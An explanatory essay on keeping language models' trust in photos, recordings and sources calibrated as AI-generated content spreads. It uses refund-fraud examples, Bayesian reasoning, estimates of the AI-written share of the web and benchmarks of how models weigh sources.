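# Keeping language models' trust in sources and evidence calibrated as synthetic content spreads

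## Why a photo, a recording or a document counts as evidence to a language model

People now give language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, photographs, recordings, scanned papers and news reports, and the models' answers and actions depend on whether those items are what they seem. For example, a customer tells an online shop that her parcel arrived crushed and attaches a photo of the box. An AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write, uses the message and photo to decide whether to refund her. The shop loses the goods and the payment if the agent accepts a fake photo, and it wrongly accuses a customer with a damaged order of lying if the agent rejects a real one.

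The agent in this example is hypothetical, but the workflow around it exists. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers about disputed refunds. They describe platforms that approve some claims automatically, based on factors such as price and certain keywords, and that assume the buyer's photo shows the real condition of the goods. Often the buyer doesn't have to send anything back. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce says easy returns rely on the same assumption, and lists crushed shipping boxes among the things AI can now fake.

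Some people have used fake photos to claim refunds. A court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud for using AI to fake photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, according to *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily. He made more than 100 refund claims, worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the undamaged fruit. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reports that the American bedding company Boll & Branch received photos of supposedly torn sheets, and one photo still had an AI watermark.

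### Where a model's trust comes from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by having it predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. For models that accept images, developers add pictures paired with text, so the model learns to use pictures in its predictions too. Later rounds of training, with human ratings and practice tasks, turn the predictor into an assistant.

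At no point need anyone write down a rule that photographs are trustworthy. The training text, though, is full of people treating them that way. Captions mostly describe what was in front of the camera, and news stories cite footage to settle what happened. A model that predicts such text well will tend to follow a picture of a crushed box with words that take the crushing for granted. "Trust", for a model, means that sort of regularity in its answers and actions, whatever may or may not be going on inside. (How strong the habit is, and which part of training produced it, only experiments can settle.)

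A model's training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has learned little or nothing in training about image generators released later. What it has learned about photographs is even more out of date than the cutoff suggests, because much of what people have written about them comes from decades when faking one took skill. Even a model trained last month has learned from that writing.

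Developers partly close the gap with retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. Retrieval could give the refund agent last week's news story about fake parcel photos, but it could equally give it a fabricated story. A fetched page is useful only if the model already has some tendency to trust sources.

### Authentic, synthetic, fabricated, true

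People arguing about fakes often confuse four properties. An item is *authentic* if it was made how and when it is claimed to have been made. It is *synthetic* if a generative model produced all or most of it. It is *fabricated* if somebody made it, with or without AI, to pass as evidence of something that did not happen. *True* describes claims, and the claim that comes with a file can be true or false whichever of the other properties the file has.

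An AI-written page that correctly states a courier's compensation limits is synthetic and true. A real photo of a box crushed last year, sent in with the caption "my parcel, this morning", is authentic, but the caption is false. If an honest customer threw the crushed box away and then generated a picture of how it looked, the picture would be synthetic and not authentic, even though the parcel did arrive crushed. A shop might reasonably refuse to accept the picture, but an agent would be wrong to conclude that nothing happened to the parcel just because AI made the picture.

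An authentic photo can also mislead if someone staged the scene. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for two girls' photographs of fairies. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, recounts that Kodak's technicians refused to certify the negatives but agreed that they showed no signs of faking. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed cardboard drawings of fairies, which the camera had recorded accurately. Similarly, a customer can stamp on her own box and present an unaltered photo of it as evidence of damage in transit. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to modern origin records. A valid signature on a file can document how somebody produced it, but doesn't establish whether the event in the picture took place.

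### What the photo is worth

How far should the photo move the agent? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the photo = odds before the photo × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for "the parcel arrived damaged" and E for "the claimant sent a convincing photo of the damage":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the photo is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 90% of honest claimants send such a photo and only 1% of dishonest ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. An agent that starts at even odds ends at 90 to 1, a credence (the probability it assigns to the claim) of 90/91, or 98.9%. If better image generators let 30% of dishonest claimants send such a photo, the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and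 the agent should go from even odds to only 3 to 1, or 75%.

The two calculations differ only in how easily a dishonest customer can get such a photo, and that determines how strong the photo is as evidence. The photo itself and the numbers for honest customers are the same in both. The amount of AI-generated material in the world is not in the formula, so it could double through birthday cards and cartoons without changing either percentage.

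The formula uses how often dishonest claimants actually send such a photo, which depends on motive as well as ease. Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that what weakens video evidence is the propensity of convincing and relevant fakes to turn up in a given setting, which depends on both ability and motive. If the mere existence of fakes were enough, the huge stock of pornographic deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people) should weaken a video of a politician's speech, and it is hard to see why it would. If the mere ability to make fakes were enough, a video of a politician uttering a slur and a video of the same politician uttering a platitude should be equally doubtful, since both are equally easy to fake. I see no reason to reject Harris's view. In a refund queue, every dishonest claimant already has the motive, so only ease can vary.

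The starting odds matter too. If 19 in 20 claimants are honest, a ratio of 3 still gives the agent odds of 57 to 1, or 98.3%, that the claimant is honest. In a group of accounts where only one claimant in five is honest, a ratio of 90 gives 95.7% and a ratio of 3 gives 43%. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 interviewed, recommends roughly this approach to platforms. He suggests that software clear small, ordinary claims, and that frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders go to a person, who can also look at the packing video and the courier's records.

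Adding more photos strengthens the evidence less than one might expect. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the items are independent given whether the claim is true. Three photos with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 27 if faking one didn't make it easier to fake the next. But current generators can keep the same object consistent across many pictures, and Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement among images made from common references is weak corroboration. If anyone who can fake one angle can fake all of them, the combined ratio is still only about 3.

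Whether the agent should pay a claim depends on the cost of each possible mistake as well as on its credence. If it is 75% confident that a customer is honest, paying is still better as long as wrongly refusing an honest customer costs the shop more than a third of what wrongly paying a dishonest one does. The agent can therefore lower its credence a lot and still approve most small claims.

### More suspicious, or more accurate?

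A model is *calibrated* when its credences match how often claims turn out to be true, so about three quarters of the claims to which it assigns 75% should be true. An agent whose habits date from the first calculation will still assign 98.9% in a world where 75% is right, and so becomes miscalibrated even though it hasn't changed.

Besides calibration, an agent needs *discrimination*, the ability to separate real items from fabricated ones. With even starting odds and a ratio of 3, a quarter of the photos that reach the agent are fabricated. That share is the *base rate* of fabrication in this setting. An agent that answers "75% likely to be real" to every photo is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which photos are fabricated.

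Psychologists measure discrimination with two counts. A hit is a fabricated item that the judge calls fake, and a false alarm is an authentic item that the judge calls fake. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures discrimination, and zero means guessing. The second, c, is the *criterion*, which measures how readily the judge calls things fake and is negative for a judge quick to do so. When a judge gives graded scores, plotting hits against false alarms at every possible threshold produces the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random fabricated item gets a more suspicious score than a random authentic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

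The table gives invented round numbers for three judges. The AUC column assumes that suspicion scores for real and fabricated photos follow bell curves of equal width.

| Judge | Hits per 100 fabricated | False alarms per 100 authentic | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| More suspicious | 80 | 40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| More discriminating | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

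The suspicious judge catches 20 more fakes than the original but also wrongly flags 20 more photos from honest customers, so both still classify 140 of the 200 photos correctly. A test on fakes alone would show a large improvement.

In most real queues, the added suspicion catches fewer additional fakes than it flags additional real photos, because authentic photos outnumber fabricated ones. Take 1,000 photos of which 50 are fabricated. The original judge catches 30 fakes and flags 190 real photos, while the suspicious judge catches 40 fakes and flags 380 real photos. The suspicious judge's accusations are also weaker evidence. It is only twice as likely to flag a fake as a real photo (80% against 40%), while the original judge was three times as likely (60% against 20%). *Blanket distrust* is greater suspicion of authentic and fabricated items alike, with little or no improvement in telling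 them apart.

In the parcel case, having the third judge screen photos before the refund agent sees them makes a photo that passes stronger evidence of an honest claim, because the judge can partly tell real photos from fake ones. Of honest claimants, 90% send a photo and 80% of those photos pass, or 72% overall. Of dishonest claimants, 30% send a photo and 20% of those pass, or 6% overall. A photo that passes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12, which would raise a 50% probability that the claim is honest to 92%.

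### Fallis, Rini and Habgood-Coote

Philosophers worked out much of this while deepfakes were still mostly unconvincing. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, uses a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms to argue that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that, on this measure, a signal carries information about a state of affairs when the signal is more probable if that state holds than if it does not. The larger the ratio of these two probabilities, which is the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries.

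Fallis draws an analogy with snakes. Venomous coral snakes have bright bands, which predators avoid. Some harmless king snakes have evolved nearly the same bands, and where they are common, the bands are a poorer sign of venom, even though coral snakes haven't changed. Harris adds that the loss depends on who is looking, since a snake expert can tell the two species apart and loses little. A model should therefore weigh a photo according to the kind of photo, the setting, and its own skill at spotting fakes.

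Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that information is lost but deny that the loss is serious. They argue that animal signals survive mimicry because certain mechanisms keep them mostly honest, and that photography has the same mechanisms: sender and receiver often share an interest in accuracy, the camera's automatic operation constrains what it records, faking is harder than being honest, and cheats get punished. In 2022 they pointed out that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of time. That argument is now weaker, at least for still images, because users of current generators can describe a scene in ordinary language and correct it over a few turns. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledged that a signal may lose its value as evidence once honest and dishonest versions become equally easy to produce. Refund photos are now close to that point, and the buyer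 and seller have no shared interest in the outcome. Cheats can still be punished, as the man in Hunan was.

Rini is concerned instead with testimony, which gives people most of what they know about public events and which recordings keep honest. Sometimes recordings do this by *acute correction*, as when a tape showed Richard Nixon ordering the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation after he had denied for months that he knew of the cover-up. More often they do it by *passive regulation*, because people who might be on tape have a reason to speak carefully. Rini calls this role an *epistemic backstop*. Her main fear is that people will come to distrust all recordings by reflex, so that someone in Nixon's position could call the tape a fake and nobody could show otherwise.

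Rini argues that photographs stayed credible after Photoshop because video could back them up, and that convincing video used to be impossible to produce overnight. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were damning because nobody could have faked them in time. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese merchants who now similarly ask buyers for video from several angles. This check works as long as the second recording is harder to fake than the first.

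Reflexive distrust of recordings is still only a prediction about people, but one careless instruction may be enough to produce it in a model. A refund agent that dismisses every photo protects the shop from fraud but leaves honest customers with no way to prove anything. A news assistant that dismisses all footage lets any public figure claim that a recording is fake, an excuse Nixon didn't have. According to Rini, blanket distrust does harm beyond the false alarms in the table, because people speak more carefully when a recording could contradict them, even if nobody ever checks what they said.

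Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini has misdescribed what is at risk. Rini holds that a recording gives viewers something like direct perception of an event, with no need to rely on whoever made it, and that deepfakes would reduce recordings to testimony. Habgood-Coote answers that viewers have always relied on the practices by which photographers, editors and publishers make and circulate pictures, and on the norms for punishing cheating. If so, deepfakes weaken a practice that was already imperfect, and the change is one of degree, as it is on Fallis's account.

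The history supports Habgood-Coote's view. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert posed actors, pasted the heads of Communards onto their bodies and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities. American newspapers ran doctored photographs for decades. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Matters improved because news photographers began to stake their reputations on accuracy and made "faker" an insult, and cameras had little to do with it.

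Habgood-Coote also relied on the poor quality of deepfakes in 2022, which no longer holds, but the argument about practices does not depend on it. That argument also gives less reason for trust in settings that have hardly any practice to rely on. Wang Jialin, a lawyer quoted by 肖, notes that a platform may only close a cheat's account, and the cheat can then open another. Uploading may also compress the picture and remove the data that could have shown where it came from.

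Much of the text from which language models learned to trust photographs came from settings where an editor had checked the picture and the photographer could lose a career over a fake. That trust may have been sound there, but it is a poor guide to a file from an anonymous account with money at stake. An image of a crushed box deserves more weight when it comes from a courier's own damage report than when it comes from the claimant, even if the two files are identical.

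## Estimating how much of each kind of evidence is now synthetic or fabricated

Anyone who wants to correct a model's trust needs a target, meaning the share of synthetic or fabricated items that the model ought to expect in a given setting. Without one, nobody can tell a correction from blanket distrust. The usual case for correcting models at all is an argument with four premises:

1. In older training data, people had written nearly all the text, and most photographs, recordings and documents were authentic.
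2. Models trained on those data came to trust each kind of evidence about as much as it deserved at the time.
3. The share of synthetic and fabricated items has since risen.
4. Later training has not brought the models' trust into line with the new share.

If all four are true, today's models trust too much.

### Is trained-in trust out of date?

Almost all older text was written by humans. No program that could write web pages in bulk was in wide use before 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a strict commercial detector on 20,100 pages archived before that year, and it flagged only two as AI-generated. We can assume less about older photographs, because doctored pictures and false captions are old problems. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected notes that users of X had attached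 to posts they considered misleading. Of about 66,000 notes on images, 60.2% concerned authentic pictures in a false context, 23.3% edited pictures and 16.3% AI-generated ones, so even a model trained only on authentic pictures would have had reason to doubt their captions.

Showing that models learned the right amount of trust is harder. Training data seldom label a picture as real or fake, so a model can't learn the rate of fakes by counting them. It can learn from how people write about pictures, but people mostly discuss a picture's authenticity when somebody disputes it. The model's trust in pictures could therefore be too high, too low or about right for the old rate of fakes.

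Synthetic web text has certainly increased. There are many known cases of synthetic or fabricated photographs, recordings and documents, but almost no estimates of how common they are.

One objection to the fourth premise is that recent training data contain many warnings about deepfakes, which might make a model too suspicious. Some evidence supports this. About 11% of the notes that Chrysidis and colleagues collected mention AI, compared with under 1% of the posts themselves. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), most of the American adults surveyed believed that they were meeting more false information as AI text spread, but the team's fact-checks did not confirm this. A model that learns from such commentary could come to expect more fakes than there are. It could also learn to repeat the warnings while still accepting every photo submitted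 with a refund request, since a news article about deepfakes looks nothing like a customer-service chat.

Newer data also contain more AI-written pages, but these are unlabeled, so training on them doesn't teach a model which pages to doubt. The staleness argument is therefore a good reason to measure how much models trust evidence, but it doesn't establish which way they err. The same model could trust a claimant's photo too much and a news agency's too little.

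### How much web text AI writes

Recent estimates of AI's share of web text run from 10% to 50%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) examined 490,000 English pages from 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training. It found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10% of the July 2026 sample. Dolezal and colleagues put the share at 35% of new websites by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts it at 49.9% of new articles in early 2026. Graphite sells search-engine optimisation, which helps clients' pages rank well in search results.

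| Estimate | Pages counted | Date of the pages | Detector and rule | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, all pages | English pages in Common Crawl | Any age, archived July 2026 | Open Pangram, score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, dated pages | The same, if the page's code gives a date | Published since ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites in the Internet Archive | First archived by mid-2025 | Pangram v3, "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" | 35% |
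| Graphite | English articles and listicles in Common Crawl | Published January to March 2026 | Average of three detectors, mostly AI | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with at least 500 characters of main text | Any age, archived August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 32.8% |

Much of the difference comes from the age of the pages. A snapshot of the web includes pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. If AI wrote 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT's release and none of the older ones, an overall share of 10% would mean that about 29% of all pages were published after the release. This check is rough, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and those may not be typical.

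Graphite's figure is the highest partly because it kept only pages with a kind of markup that publishers add to help search engines recognise articles, which probably favours sites designed to attract search traffic. Its threshold can't explain the high figure, since it counted an article only if most of the text appeared to be AI-generated. In Graphite's tests, each of its three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed fewer than 2% of articles that current models had written from a simple prompt. Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had edited. In separate research, it found that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, so a model that finds its pages through a search engine may encounter far fewer of them.

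Rates also differ widely by kind of site. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues' corrected figures are higher but in nearly the same order: 29.5%, 14.6%, 6.1% and 5.8%. They also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and estimated 11.6% for the top group and 27.5% for the bottom group. They cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found detectable AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers.

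### Correcting a detector's reading

Every one of these studies relies on detectors that make mistakes. *Sensitivity* is another name for the hit rate, and *specificity* is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The pages a detector flags are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

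Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 10% of pages. The true share is 0.08 / 0.88, or 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 91 would be AI-written. The detector would catch 82 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the 909 human pages, for a total of 100 flags.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and flags 1% of a sample, the estimated share of AI-written pages in that sample is zero, whatever the detector's sensitivity. The detector Pew Research Center used flagged about 1% of .com pages even before ChatGPT existed, which Pew attributes to false alarms. In early 2026, it flagged 0.76% of 669 .gov pages, or about five pages. That result is consistent with anything from no AI writing on government sites to AI writing on a percent or two of their pages.

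The correction estimates the overall share of synthetic or fabricated items, but it doesn't make individual flags reliable. As with the refund photos, most flags are wrong when such items are rare. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), AI wrote 1% of the essays, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the human-written ones. Only about 16% of the essays it flags were written by AI.

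A detector's error rates have to be measured on the same kind of material it is being used to survey. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text in a standard test set. It then flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. In the example above, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4.5% would lower the estimate from 9.1% to 6.4%, and raising it to 28.5% would make the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. It also recalculates the correction thousands of times with slightly different error rates, because it estimated those rates from only 164 examples.

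One good way to find a detector's false-alarm rate is to run it on older items of the same kind. Elazar and Antoniak did this with scientific papers from 2020 to 2022 in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026). They assumed that their detectors missed nothing, so their corrected shares are too low if the detectors did miss papers. The threshold also has to stay fixed. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the detector GPTZero gave about ten times as many false alarms on pre-ChatGPT essays when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

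No correction formula can give a useful estimate when the detector misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in one set of an AI agent's conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Applying the correction to the judge's count gives an estimate of zero or less. A related problem is that image detectors get worse at spotting fakes as generators improve, so a correction that uses last year's sensitivity will underestimate this year's share of fakes.

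The correction also helps with the most puzzling disagreement in the table, between the figures of 10% (Bestvater and colleagues) and 32.8% (Visokay and colleagues) for AI-written English pages. Both teams used the same open detector and the same archive, a month apart. Assuming 1% false alarms and the 72% sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured on one test set, the 10% figure becomes about 13%. It would rise to 32.8% only if the detector had missed more than 70% of AI-written pages. That isn't impossible, since Bestvater and colleagues seem to have used a stricter threshold and the two teams prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues also left out short pages, where they think detectors are weakest.

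There is also reason to doubt the higher figure. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their second detector did hardly better than chance on web pages. Their model still puts AI's share in 2019 at between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how central the site was, when the real share must have been close to zero. It also can't separate a change in the main detector's sensitivity after 2022 from a change in the amount of AI text, except by assumption. Their stated interval of 32.2% to 33.4% is surely too narrow. Until somebody explains the gap, it is best to treat 10% and 33% as the ends of a range.

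### AI-written does not mean false

None of these figures measures the share of pages that are false. To test whether the web was becoming less accurate, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each sampled site and asked 50 people to look them up. If AI text were spreading errors, months with more of it should have had more refuted claims. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

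The test was small enough to miss a sizeable change. Each checker handled five articles, so together they covered at most 250 over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. The analysis also compared months with one another, not AI-written pages with human-written ones. It is weak evidence that AI-written pages are as accurate as others, but it gives no reason for a model to treat AI-written pages as false.

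If AI-written and human-written pages are wrong equally often, learning that AI wrote a page should not change a model's confidence in its claims. Knowing this matters more when human authorship is part of the claim, as with an eyewitness account or a customer's review, because an AI has not seen the accident or used the product.

### Photographs, recordings and documents

Nobody has published a rate for fabricated refund photos. Zhang and colleagues spoke to 29 people in the trade and describe many kinds of fraud, but they don't report what share of claims is fraudulent. Platforms' own records would not provide a reliable rate either. One platform worker told the researchers that refund requests of up to 20 yuan with no return of the item are mostly approved directly and written off as a loss, so nobody learns which ones were honest.

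Even disputed claims can be misclassified. 肖 describes a clothes seller who agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up the garment. The buyer's photo showed suspiciously neat zigzag cuts, and the original bow and pattern were missing. When the seller pointed this out, the buyer withdrew the claim, then filed it again the next day, and the platform paid. A count based on the platform's decisions would treat that claim as honest.

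A count of AI images would also miss fraud that uses authentic photos of deliberate damage. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had seen buyers rip clothes and break mirrors to get refunds. One merchant found the same manipulated photo in claims against four shops, so a few fakes can support many claims.

Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) says that companies now accept images of passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars in place of the things themselves. Allianz UK (2026) reports more than 34,200 cases of insurance fraud of all kinds in a year, but doesn't say how many involved AI. It describes fraudsters who take photos of cars from the internet and add damage with AI. In one case, according to Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*,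 somebody copied a picture of a van from its owner's social media page, added a crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs.

Aviva (2026) likewise mentions AI-generated documents among its frauds, and Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images, particularly in motor insurance. Neither gives a share. The most striking figure, which Hever (2026) repeats in *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, is a 300% rise in doctored claim photos at one British insurer in a single year. A model would need the starting share to estimate how common these photos now are, because a 300% rise could take the share from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, or from 1% to 4%.

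The vendor Ventavid reviewed 18 insurance markets up to September 2026 and found no published data on the share of claim photos that were AI-generated. Insurers' internal counts are probably too low. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, 58% of insurers were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32% were as confident about deepfakes.

For documents, Wu and colleagues cite the identity-checking company Entrust, which found that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. That figure includes forgeries made with any software, not only AI, and it doesn't measure how many of all submitted documents were fake. For voice recordings there are individual cases, such as fraudsters' use of cloned executives' voices against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, but no rate. For court exhibits,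 Wu and colleagues list forged contracts, seals and notices as plausible dangers but give no rate.

For breaking news, the notes on X are the best data available, but they have the same limitation as Entrust's data. AI made 16.3% of the images that users flagged as misleading, not 16.3% of all images. If users attached such notes to one news image in 100, the AI-made images among them would be only 0.16% of all news images. Most of the misleading images, and 75.6% of the misleading videos, were authentic material with a false caption, so a model should start by checking when and where a picture first appeared, which would catch more of them than looking for signs of AI.

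### Setting a target

A single target for all evidence would be wrong nearly everywhere. Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share of the web in all languages at 24%. A model that applied this figure to every kind of page would overestimate the share on government sites at least fourfold and, if Graphite is right, underestimate the share among new articles by about half. The figure doesn't apply to photographs at all. A target has to specify the kind of evidence, the channel it came through, the date, and whether the sender had a motive to deceive.

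Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of English-only pages has been growing by about 11 percentage points a year since January 2025, so a target for such pages can be off by five points after six months. The item's age also matters. A page that an archive captured in 2015 is almost certainly human-written, but a letter dated 2015 that somebody scans and uploads today could have been fabricated yesterday.

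In the sample table below, the "measured" ranges come from the studies above. The "assumed" ranges are guesses that show the form a target should take, and anyone running a real system should replace them.

| Evidence and channel, late 2026 | What the share counts | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of any age on a .com site | AI-written or AI-edited | 9–30% | Measured: Bestvater and colleagues; Visokay and colleagues |
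| Page of any age on a .edu or .gov site | AI-written or AI-edited | 0–6% | Measured: the same two studies |
| English web article published since 2025 | AI-written or AI-edited | 35–50% | Measured: Dolezal and colleagues; Graphite |
| Image that users of X have called misleading | AI-generated | 16–30% | Lower end measured by Chrysidis and colleagues; upper end assumed, because the number is rising |
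| Refund photo from a new account, no return required | Fabricated | 2–30% | Assumed |
| Refund photo from a customer with a long, clean record | Fabricated | 0.1–2% | Assumed |
| Car-damage photo from the claimant | Fabricated | 0.5–10% | Assumed |
| Car-damage photo from the insurer's own inspector | Fabricated | Under 0.5% | Assumed |
| Voice message from an unknown number asking for an urgent transfer | Fabricated | 10–90% | Assumed; too wide to use, so call the person back |
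| Court exhibit whose authenticity one side disputes | Fabricated | None | No rate known; ask for the original and its history |

A random audit is the surest way to narrow an assumed range. A shop could pick 300 refund claims at random, including some that its system would normally approve unchecked, and ask for the goods back for each one. If none of the 300 is fabricated, the true share is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% limit after finding none in *n* cases is roughly 3/*n*. If six are fabricated, the best estimate is 2% and the plausible range is about 0.7% to 4.3%. The shop would have to repeat the audit from time to time, since cheats change their methods once they start getting caught.

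A wide range is sometimes enough to decide what to do. If an estimated 2% to 30% of photos from new accounts are fabricated, a refund agent that knows nothing else should be 70% to 98% confident that such a photo is genuine. Assuming a genuine photo means an honest claim, the shop should still pay at 70% by the cost comparison from the parcel case, provided a wrong refusal costs it more than about 43% of what a wrong payment does. A shop well above that threshold can keep paying these claims without an audit.

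## Measuring how much weight a model gives to a source

A target for how much weight a model should give a kind of evidence is useful only if someone can measure how much weight the model gives it now. Researchers usually ask the model a question, tell it that a source gave a particular answer, ask again, and compare the change in its response with the source's known reliability.

If the model answers with probabilities, the change gives a likelihood ratio:

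implied likelihood ratio = odds after the evidence / odds before it

Percentage points are a poor substitute for the ratio because they depend on where the model started. A ratio of 4 raises a credence of 50% to 80%, a change of 30 points, but raises a credence of 90% only to 97.3%, a change of 7.3 points. The benchmark in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids this problem by using the change in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the implied ratio.

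The comparison also needs a standard from outside the model. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) correlates models' updates with likelihood ratios computed from the same models' probabilities. A model could do well on that test and still give photographs far too much weight, because its likelihood ratios may be out of date.

An accuracy stated in the prompt is one simple outside standard for how much weight a model should give a source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models answered four-option questions after a hint from a source with a stated accuracy, r. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, the correct likelihood ratio is 3r/(1 − r). Raising r from 5% to 95% should therefore multiply the odds on the hinted answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in a Qwen model and 1.5 in a Gemma model.

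The weight a source's answer deserves also depends on which mistakes the source makes, as a formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on four-option questions and answers B. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 12. If it answers B every time it is wrong, the ratio is only 4. Dishonest refund claimants are like the second case, since they always say the goods arrived damaged.

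### A test with 132 news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adjust for the reliability of real news sites. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, has 4,248 questions with numeric answers. Some come from existing trivia and common-sense tests, and some from real search queries. The rest ask about American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics, often for obscure years and countries, so that models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

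For each trial, the researchers multiplied the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 and attributed the result to one of 132 news sites. Each site had a popularity score and a reliability score that combined the ratings of several organisations. The researchers first had the model answer the question without a source. They then told it what the site had supposedly said and asked, "What do you think now?"

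The researchers proposed three rules, which they call axioms, and a measure for each. The first two measures are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

1. A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. *Source discernment* is the correlation between the size of the change and the source's reliability.
2. A model should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was. *Truth discernment* is the correlation between the size of the change and the improvement on offer, which is |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|.
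3. A model with a correct first answer should keep it when a source contradicts it. *Correct defense* is the share of such cases in which it does.

For example, suppose a model says that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54. If a newspaper supposedly says 108, the improvement from adopting its answer (the model's error minus the newspaper's) is 4 − 54 = −50, and the model should hardly change its answer. If the newspaper supposedly says 54, the improvement is 4 − 0 = 4.

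In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, average agreement with the rules ranged from 7.6 to 8.1 on a nine-point scale. The second and third rules are still odd as instructions, because a model has no sure way to identify which of its answers are correct. If it assigns a correct answer a probability of only 60%, a reliable source that disagrees should sometimes lead it to change that answer. Those two measures are therefore best used to score results.

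Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment was close to zero, at 0.03 overall with a range of 0.019 to 0.06. The effect of popularity was about twice as large but still tiny, at 0.07. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites making the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

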